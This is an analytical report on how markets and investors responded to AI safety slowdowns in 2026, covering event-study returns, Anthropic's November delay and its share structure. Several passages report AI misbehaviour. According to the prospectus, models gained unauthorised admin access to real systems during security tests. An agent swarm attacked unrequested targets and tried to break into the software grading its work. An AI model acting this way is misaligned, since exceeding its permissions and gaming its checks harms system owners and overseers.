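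The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 investors concluded that developers might need far fewer chips, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then. In July 2026 the heaviest losses fell on other Chinese developers, such as Zhipu, which had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until Kimi K3 overtook it. Alibaba and Tencent also build good open models, but they can sell them through their shopping, cloud and messaging businesses, and their shares barely moved.

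These are raw returns, and Taboga warns against treating them as the effect of the releases. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Abnormal returns correct for some of this. With an assumed beta of 1.7 against the Nasdaq 100, Nvidia's abnormal return was −11.9% in January 2025 and +0.7% in July 2026. On that assumption, the market's fall accounts for all of Nvidia's loss after Kimi K3, unless Kimi K3 itself caused the market to fall.

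The delayed reaction to DeepSeek's R1 also shows a problem with event studies. Investors sold a week after the release, only once outsiders had tried the model and written about its costs. A study using the standard window of the release day and the day after would have missed the largest market reaction to any AI model.

Investors may also have misread the news. In the eighteen months after R1, cheaper models led people to use more AI, and demand for AI chips did not fall. *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, a report by 郑 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts Nvidia's value at $5.55 trillion on 4 September 2026, far more than before R1. A manager who had cut spending because of the January crash would have been misled.

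Zhipu's 35% loss over two days is some of the strongest evidence that markets reward speed. Its shareholders lost about as much, in percentage terms, as Union Carbide's did after the Bhopal gas leak, while the average chemical explosion cost shareholders 1.3% over two days. But Zhipu is a single extreme case, and shares in young AI companies swing far more than shares in chemical companies. Some of the fall may also have come from early holders selling, because both Chinese developers had listed in January and any six-month ban on such sales would have ended shortly before Kimi K3 came out.

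American developers seemed to lose less. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, but people traded futures linked to their expected value on cryptocurrency exchanges. Over the same days, the OpenAI contract fell 5.0% and the Anthropic contract fell 1.8%. Few people trade these contracts, so the prices are a rough guide at best.

### Five slowdowns in 2026

| Date | Decision | Price moves | Other news | What can be inferred |
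|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives only about 40 companies access to its Mythos Preview model | American software index −3.1% on 9 April; Anthropic not listed | A broker's downgrade of one security company; worries about private credit | Investors feared what the model could do to software companies |
| August | OpenAI reportedly pauses frontier training for two weeks | Nvidia fell on seven trading days in a row, 14–24 August; OpenAI not listed | Nvidia's results were due | Almost nothing, because the slide began before the report |
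| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Altman and others back him | On 14 September, Nvidia −3.36%, Philadelphia semiconductor index −5.86%, Nasdaq −0.56%; Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta up that morning | Higher oil prices and Treasury yields; an expected rise in interest rates | Investors probably expected developers to buy fewer chips |
| 28 September | OpenAI reportedly shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No share price for OpenAI; the Nasdaq reached a record in October | AI shares were still rising | No lasting fall in AI shares as a whole |
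| 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Anthropic about +7% at the open and +15.9% at the close | Rumours about encryption; a rebound in AI shares | One developer can delay without its shares falling, but this doesn't mean investors liked the delay |

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of weaknesses in other companies' software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Investors sold software shares heavily in the same week. According to Chauhan and Carew (2026), in *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears*, shares in several security companies fell between 4.7% and 7.7% on the morning of 9 April. Shares in ordinary business software companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Workday fell by similar amounts.

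Software shares fell even though the limited release of Mythos Preview gave software companies time to repair their products. One strategist said investors cared more about what the model had revealed, which was that existing software was weak and that AI was improving quickly compared with software companies. Keeping the model from the public did not hide this. Some of the fall had other causes. Shares in the security company Zscaler fell 8.6% after a broker stopped recommending them, and software shares had already lost more than a fifth of their value that year.

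Investors might have sold even more if Anthropic had released the model to everybody. It never did, so the market's reaction on 9 April can't be compared with its reaction to a general release. Anthropic also had no share price from which to judge whether its own investors approved.

Yicai reported on 19 August that OpenAI had suspended frontier training for two weeks because its safety systems couldn't keep up with its models. Nvidia's shares were already falling, and had been since 14 August. On 27 August they rose 8.74%, adding $441.5 billion to the company's value, after Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. That forecast moved Nvidia's share price much more than OpenAI's pause could plausibly have done.

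In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Microsoft and SoftBank own large stakes in OpenAI, but their share prices depend on too many other things to show what investors thought of a delay to one model.

### Working through 14 September

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. When American markets reopened on Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3.36%, cutting its market value by $176.6 billion to $5.08 trillion. The Nasdaq fell 0.56%.

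A share with a beta of 1.7, a plausible figure for Nvidia, would have fallen 0.95% on such a day without any news of its own. So:

**abnormal return = −3.36% − (1.7 × −0.56%) = −2.4%**

Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion before the fall, and 2.4% of that is $127 billion. It would have lost the other $50 billion on an ordinary bad day for the Nasdaq.

The $127 billion estimate depends on the beta. The loss would be $147 billion with a beta of 1.0 and $103 billion with a beta of 2.5. The estimate also depends on how much the slowdown news moved the Nasdaq itself, which includes Nvidia and several other chipmakers. If the news caused half of the index's fall, the abnormal return was −2.9%, or a loss of about $152 billion.

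Even a $152 billion change in market value could be noise. If Nvidia's unexplained daily returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, an abnormal return of at least 2.4% in either direction occurs on about one trading day in three.

The pattern across companies is harder to dismiss, because chip companies fell while some of the biggest buyers of chips rose. Broadcom fell 4.77%, AMD 4.40% and Micron 5.25%. In Europe, the chip suppliers Soitec and Aixtron fell 12.58% and 11.24%. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 5.86% (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*), so Nvidia did better than most of its industry. Among the big buyers, Alphabet rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%, according to Roytburg.

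Luria expected this split from a slowdown, with hyperscalers saving money and chipmakers losing sales. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, said investors were asking whether spending on AI would fall for the sake of safety, and how that would affect share prices and profits worldwide. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one.

On the same day, though, the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for a time, the highest since October 2023, and oil prices rose after Saudi Arabia shut an important pipeline. Traders also saw a 92% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week.

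Higher yields usually hurt the shares of fast-growing companies, because most of their profits lie far in the future. That could account for part of the fall in chip shares, and higher yields would also hurt companies that borrow heavily to build data centres. But they don't explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. The interest rate decision is a weak explanation too, because traders already thought a rise was 92% likely and share prices mostly reflected it. The call for a slowdown best explains why chipmakers fell while their customers rose, but how much of the total loss it caused is uncertain.

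Nvidia had also started to fall earlier. It lost 8.32% over the five trading days after 4 September, the last of which was 14 September. About 5% of that came in the first four days, more than the loss on 14 September itself. During that time an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, and several people inside the leading laboratories gave similar warnings. If investors had already begun to expect a slowdown, the $127 billion is too low an estimate. If they were selling for unrelated reasons, those reasons probably also explain some of the selling on 14 September.

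Amodei had called for a slowdown but hadn't announced one, so the fall in Nvidia's shares must reflect the chance of a slowdown as well as its cost. If an industry-wide slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 24%, a rise of 10 percentage points in its likelihood would lower the shares by 2.4%. A rise of 50 points in the likelihood of a mild slowdown that cut Nvidia's value by 4.8% would have the same effect. The two cases can't be told apart from the share price alone. The likelihood also depended on politics, including whether President Trump would support a slowdown.

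The fall was small compared with what came later. After a peak in early October, investors began to worry about financing and about whether AI would ever earn enough. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 20 November Nvidia had lost 47.5% in about six weeks, including 14% on that day. If chipmakers' share prices reflect safety concerns at all, doubts about profit can easily hide the effect.

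### Anthropic's delay on 30 November

Anthropic was the first leading American developer to announce a slowdown while its own shares were listed. The announcement came before trading began on a Monday, and the shares opened about 7% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed up 15.9%, on a day when the Nasdaq rose 1.45%. The closing price of $106.45 was the highest since the company went public, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*.

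Anthropic had traded for only six days before this, so its abnormal return has to be estimated with MacKinlay's cruder method for new shares, which gives 14.4%. That would be enormous for an established company, but Anthropic's shares had closed at about $97 on their first day, fallen into the $70s, and recovered to about $92 by the Friday before the announcement. If their daily movements had a standard deviation of 8%, which is plausible after such a start, a 14.4% return falls just short of statistical significance by the usual test.

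Anthropic also gave investors other news that morning that should have lowered the price if they valued speed. Amodei said the delay could last longer than six weeks if security and alignment weren't good enough by January. More than 100 further employees, including senior leaders, were moving from the teams that build models to safety and security work. He also asked lawmakers to limit how AI companies use their models to build better ones, a practice central to Anthropic's own plan.

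Three other things could have raised it.

The first is a rumour, spread by people in the industry over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. On Monday Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, considered this the main reason for the jump. The rumours had some basis. *Anthropic* (dpa-AFX, 2026), published the next day, reported that the company's AI had found weaknesses in some advanced encryption standards, although Anthropic said there was no danger.

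Gains in security companies' shares support this explanation. Palo Alto Networks rose 10.14% and CrowdStrike 8.31%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Investors have a reason to buy those shares if they fear for encryption, but not if the training of one model is delayed. In April, security shares had fallen when an Anthropic model found weaknesses in software. Investors seem to have gone from expecting AI to replace security companies to expecting it to bring them customers.

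AI shares were also recovering from the November crash. The previous week had been the best for American shares since April 2025, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Micron rose 6.7% on the day of the announcement, and two data storage makers rose more than 10%. Anthropic's shares had climbed about 17% in the few days before Amodei published anything.

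Finally, some investors already knew about a delay. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed that the company put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If this was the same delay, the share price already reflected much of the bad news before 30 November, and careful readers learned from the announcement only that the delay would last a little longer.

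Investors had read the announcement before the market opened, and share prices usually adjust to important news within minutes. The delay could therefore explain at most the initial 7% rise, and the encryption rumours, which were already circulating, may have contributed to that. The shares rose about another 8% between the open and the close, probably because of other news.

Investors could have disliked the delay and still bought the shares for other reasons. If the delay lowered Anthropic's value by 5%, other news must have raised it by about 19%. That is possible for a share price that had been so volatile, but a much larger loss from the delay is hard to believe.

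The price didn't fall back in the following days, as it might have if investors had needed time to work out the cost of the delay. The shares closed at $111.78 on 2 December and traded near $120 the next afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). But new reports about encryption came out throughout the week. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, called for faster adoption of post-quantum codes, and US agencies said the recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

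Anthropic may even have benefited from the announcement for reasons that have little to do with safety. A company that says its next model needs much tighter security also tells investors that the model will be powerful. Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Mythos Preview had the same effect. Investors may therefore have rewarded the capability that made caution necessary. They may instead have valued a careful company because it is less likely to suffer a disaster or a ban, which would explain the rise equally well.

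Alphabet's share price on the same day suggests which of these matters more. It rose 7.35% after the bank Jefferies ranked the company's Gemini Neon model among the best in the world, about as much as it fell over Bard in 2023. Other factors contributed, since AI shares were rising and Alphabet owns a stake in Anthropic. Still, the bank's ranking seems to have added several per cent to the value of a company worth trillions of dollars.

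### Why the two reactions differed

Investors appeared to react badly to the call for an industry-wide slowdown but to be indifferent to one company's delay, or even to welcome it. Part of this difference is illusory because the headlines were about Nvidia's shares on 14 September, when Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and about Anthropic's on 30 November.

Following the same shares on both days gives a fairer comparison:

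| Share or index | 14 September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | −0.56% | +1.45% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% | +1.37% |
| Nvidia, abnormal return (beta 1.7) | −2.4% | −1.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −5.86% | +2.74% |

Nvidia also did slightly worse than its beta would predict on 30 November. It fell more than 2% early in the day before recovering, but Huang was about to face questions from Congress about a personal scandal, and 1.1% is well within the share's normal movements. Chipmakers as a group did about as well as the market's movement would suggest. So the difference between the two days remains when the same shares are compared, and it is larger for the rest of the industry than for Nvidia.

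The simplest explanation is demand for chips. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, OpenAI, Google and Meta keep buying chips, and Anthropic still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered. If every developer slows down, orders fall everywhere. Chip investors therefore have much more reason to fear a joint slowdown than a delay by one company.

Developers lose more by delaying alone than by delaying together, because customers can move to rivals. If the speed view is right, Anthropic's shares should therefore fall after a lone delay and rise, or at least hold up, after a credible agreement. The first prediction failed on 30 November, though the day was too confused to be a clear test. Nobody could test the second on 14 September, because no leading American developer of Anthropic's kind had its own listed shares then.

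Chip shares rose after Amodei's essay of 30 November, even though it also asked for a slower industry, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. The demand explanation doesn't fit this well. Investors may have learned from September, when the first call didn't stop the leading developers from training. They may have thought Congress unlikely to act, or few sellers may have been left after November's crash. Each of these possibilities suggests that investors' fear of a slowdown depends heavily on mood and on whether they believe it will happen, so the 14 September reaction is a poor guide to how far a real slowdown would lower share prices.

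Waiting to release a model could also hurt a company's sales much later. On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current sales scaled to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Nasdaq fell 2.4% on the news. According to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI, fell 9.5%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12.2%. Anthropic rose 4.1%. One analyst thought customers had switched developers rather than stopped buying AI, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing well.

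The speed view predicts flat sales after a company shelves a model. But customers may have left for other reasons, such as price or the quality of rival products, and OpenAI was without a new flagship for only part of the period, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The encryption news was also still lifting Anthropic's shares that week, which could also explain their gain. An event study of 28 September would have missed any cost of shelving the model, because investors learned about the sales more than two months after the decision.

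## Whether investors have changed what AI companies do

Share prices can move without anybody changing a decision. A better test of investors' influence is to look at what companies did when investors wanted to influence a decision. Several of the best-known cases involve companies that were not publicly traded at the time. Their investors had other ways to apply pressure, such as attaching conditions to their money.

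| Case | What investors did | What the company did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, 2023 | Pressed for his return; Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff | Reinstated him after five days | Nearly all the staff threatened to leave |
| OpenAI restructures, 2024–25 | Made billions of dollars conditional on it | Removed limits on investors' returns, but the charity kept control | Managers wanted it too; state officials set limits |
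| Grok image scandal, January 2026 | Gave xAI $20 billion | Restricted the image tool | Bans and investigations |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Gave it $30 billion that month; no known demand | Adopted nonbinding goals | Competition |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026 | Some urged a settlement | Went to court | Refusing cost it little |
| Shareholder resolutions on AI | Cast minority votes in favour | No known change to any model | Founders control many of the votes |
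| OpenAI rules out a 2026 listing | No known demand | Stayed private | Safety work, or a poor moment to sell |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | No known demand | Waited at least six weeks | Security, staff and critics |

### How OpenAI's investors got their way

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The limit for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. The charity's board controlled the company, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

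On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to take him back, and some looked into suing. They couldn't outvote the directors, but Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to accept unless the board resigned.

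The staff had money at stake as well. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Altman returned after five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Investors clearly influenced this decision, but they needed the staff's support. Microsoft's offer would have had little effect if nobody had wanted to take it, but it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal, concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. This conflicts with the common description of the affair as investors defeating directors who cared about safety.

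The affair still suggests that a board may be unable to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority over the company but couldn't use it once the staff and the main investor sided with the chief executive.

Investors got more of what they wanted from OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for the money back if the company did not adopt a more conventional structure within two years. In 2025 a group led by SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but that could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

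In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its charity's control of the business. Former employees, Elon Musk and other critics objected. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charity, had the power to challenge the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of it. The restructuring went through in October 2025 and made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation. The charity holds about 26% of it and appoints its directors, and Microsoft holds about 27%.

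OpenAI no longer limits investors' returns. Under the old rule, an early investor who had put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion and gained nothing from any success beyond that. Now they gain from every further dollar of value, which gives them more reason to want OpenAI to win the AI race. State officials provided the protection for safety decisions. Delaware's attorney general required the directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

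This is the clearest case of investors changing how an AI developer works, because they tied money to the change in advance. But OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, since it would help them raise more money, so the conditions may mainly have sped it up. The change was also to the company's legal form, and nobody has shown that these investors made OpenAI release a particular model sooner.

In September 2026 Altman ruled out listing OpenAI that year and said that safety work came first. If that was his real reason, he seems to have expected public shareholders to make careful decisions harder, as the speed view predicts, and to have kept the company private to avoid that pressure. This would be an example of managers acting on a reaction they expect, which Bliss and Flannery's method could not detect. But OpenAI shelved a model later that month, and a company with problems in its next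 product has an ordinary commercial reason to delay selling shares.

### Raising money in the middle of a scandal

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. On 6 January, while regulators in several countries were demanding explanations, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target.

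The investors had probably agreed most of the terms before the scandal grew, so their investment doesn't show that they approved of what Grok was doing, though it does suggest that the scandal wasn't serious enough to make them back out. xAI soon limited the image tool to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's regulator opened an investigation, and xAI then stopped the tool from undressing real people in photographs. Pressure from governments and the public explains these changes much better than pressure from investors. Most of the victims had no business relationship with xAI, and evidence from industrial accidents and pollution suggests that shareholders lose little when a company harms outsiders unless regulators or courts step in.

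Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a list of goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. Some safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry.

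The timing suggests that investors may have influenced the change, but there is no sign that any of them asked for it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Even if that explanation is true, investors may have contributed, because they expect the developers they fund to keep up with rivals. But Anthropic had raised billions of dollars while the old promise was in force, so the promise had not kept investors away.

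### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the American government is the best example of a developer resisting pressure from its investors. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to press reports, some investors urged Anthropic to settle.

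Anthropic sued instead. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company that the government had retaliated against it and violated its free speech rights, as Nolan reported. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Eight months after the dispute began, the company had not given in.

Holding out was easier because it did Anthropic little harm. The company's value rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion by June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A few investors may have privately asked for a settlement, but investors as a whole were paying more and more for the company. The refusal may also have helped it recruit. A company short of money might have responded differently, and the dispute was about who may use Anthropic's models, so it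 is weak evidence about whether investors could make the company release a model sooner.

### Votes that founders can block

Shareholders of listed companies can also propose resolutions, but those on AI have won few votes, partly because founders control so many. A resolution that the founders oppose can get at most 39.2% of the vote at Meta and 47.1% at Alphabet.

At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, more than a third of shareholder votes in December 2024 supported a request for a report on how the company obtains training data. Assuming the founders of Meta and Alphabet voted against similar proposals there in 2026, those proposals won about a quarter of the votes the founders did not control. The difference may reflect the general decline in support for such proposals since 2024.

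Even a majority vote would not force a company to act, because shareholder resolutions like these are normally only advisory. Vote counts also miss some successes, because sponsors sometimes withdraw a resolution when the company agrees to the request before the meeting.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has separated ownership from control more than Meta or Alphabet has, and it disclosed this to investors in its prospectus of 26 October 2026, before they bought shares.

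The document also contains unusually long risk warnings, which make up about 30% of the text according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026). Meta's prospectus had about 15,600 words of them. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it also said that its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are incomplete.

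Some of the warnings describe events that have already happened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also told investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that it may become worse at measuring whether they are aligned.

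Commentators disagree about how candid this is. Mills calls it unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus presents the harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He helped compile a register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus omits some of them, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on software.

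Both judgements of its candour can be right, because a prospectus has a narrow purpose. It must tell buyers what could cost them money, and a thorough warning also makes it harder for them to sue later. Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in court.

Anthropic gave investors little reason to expect it to sacrifice much to slow down. It said its success depends largely on building the best models, and that those models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic did not plan to slow down alone.

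Investors read all this and still bid the shares up on the first day. Some analysts do treat rogue AI as a cost. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, one said it could bring lawsuits, stricter regulation, higher security spending, slower deployments and a loss of customers' trust. But the analyst counts slower deployments among the harms, so an investor who thinks this way wants Anthropic to avoid both accidents and the delays that prevent them.

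### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of ordinary stock, and the public can buy only Class A. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the others divide up control:

- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however much new stock Anthropic issues.
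- **Class T** is a single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect most of the directors. It never expires.
- **Class E** gives employees other than the founders a vote on a few specified matters.
- **Class N** has no vote, and its owners are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.

Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Buyers accepted this, as investors in technology companies often do. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't show that founders' control causes good returns, because the most promising companies are also the ones that can insist on it.

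Anthropic's founders control far more of the company than they own. They have about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together. That is roughly 10% of the company, judging by the 846.8 million shares, about 5%, that Anthropic put into a public benefit fund. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and a majority of the votes.

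If public shareholders wanted Anthropic to release a model that the founders thought was dangerous, the shareholders could not replace the directors or force a sale. Anthropic's public benefit status also gives the directors legal cover for a cautious decision, because they must consider the people the company affects and humanity's long-term benefit as well as shareholders' interests.

Shareholders would be equally powerless if the founders wanted to release a model that shareholders thought was dangerous. The public benefit duty would give outsiders little help, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce it, and at a listed company they must own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by a model could sue over the harm itself, but not over the company's failure to balance their interests.

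The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to prevent such decisions. It cannot set strategy or run the company from day to day (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so its power comes mainly from choosing directors. Its four trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to influence from investors.

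Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. OpenAI's experience in 2023 is most relevant here. If the trust's directors tried to stop a release that the founders supported, the employees could decide the outcome, and many of them own shares that the release might make more valuable. Shareholders without effective votes could therefore affect the decision indirectly, because their trading sets the value of the employees' stock.

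The founders also have reason to care about the share price. At $100 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $24 billion, so a 10% fall costs each of them $2.4 billion. If they give most of it away as promised, only about $480 million of that loss would come out of what they plan to keep.

Public shareholders' votes would count only if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share. Its votes then follow the way the Class A holders voted, so ordinary investors could settle the founders' dispute. But the board and managers decide when to train or release a model, and such decisions would rarely reach a shareholder vote. The special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it, but the trust would still choose most of the directors.

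### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the November delay, but the share price is unlikely to have caused the decision. If this was the delay described in the October prospectus, Anthropic chose it before its shares began trading. Its managers may still have considered how buyers in the coming share sale would react, but no evidence has emerged that investors asked them to wait.

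Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay and said no particular incident had prompted it. In his September essay, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

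Investors should favour some of this caution even if they care only about money. A thief who copied a model would take Anthropic's most valuable asset, so spending six weeks making theft harder protects shareholders as well as the public. The work on alignment is harder to explain by financial self-interest, since much of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on people other than shareholders.

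Employees probably put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders did. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international tools for slowing down automated AI research. They said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the delay. According to Nolan, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, days after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

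Amodei thinks the competition for staff makes companies safer. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Competition for staff can restrain developers independently of share prices, although this account comes from Amodei, who has a strong interest in believing it.

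A less flattering explanation is that caution advertises the product. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it was reportedly preparing to sell shares. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) thought the decision could help the company in the long run. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a conditional slowdown. Bloomberg noted that critics call this "doom marketing". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slower race while his company was winning it. A rule that slows everyone tends to protect whoever is ahead. That argument applies to Amodei's proposals for the whole industry, but not to a delay by Anthropic alone, which gives its rivals time to catch up.

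### How much the delay postpones danger

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the group's model of AI progress slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and continued the rest of its research.

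Results from the same model suggest that the waiting periods Amodei proposed, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones, would achieve more. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has promised to try 14. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at almost everything.

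| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a 60–90 day wait | About 3.5–5 months for a 60–90 day wait | 126 days |

A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by 37 days because the company must wait again after each new frontier model. The delay isn't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland warns that they are very uncertain. They also depend on the rule lasting throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has called its own 14-day wait an experiment.

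In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei believes pausing development altogether is neither possible nor desirable, but in September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

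Even one year is more than 100 times the two or three days that the forecasters expect from the November delay. Anthropic's shareholders may have tolerated that delay because it affected them so little. The company's next model may arrive six weeks late, but its research continues and customers can still use its existing models. No leading developer with listed shares has tried a year-long delay, so it is unknown how shareholders would react to one.

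## Whether lenders limit spending on AI data centres

A shortage of credit could slow AI developers even if their shareholders wanted them to move quickly. Most developers earn less than the data centres they need cost, so they have to borrow, and lenders have reasons to be more cautious than shareholders.

### Why lenders might be stricter

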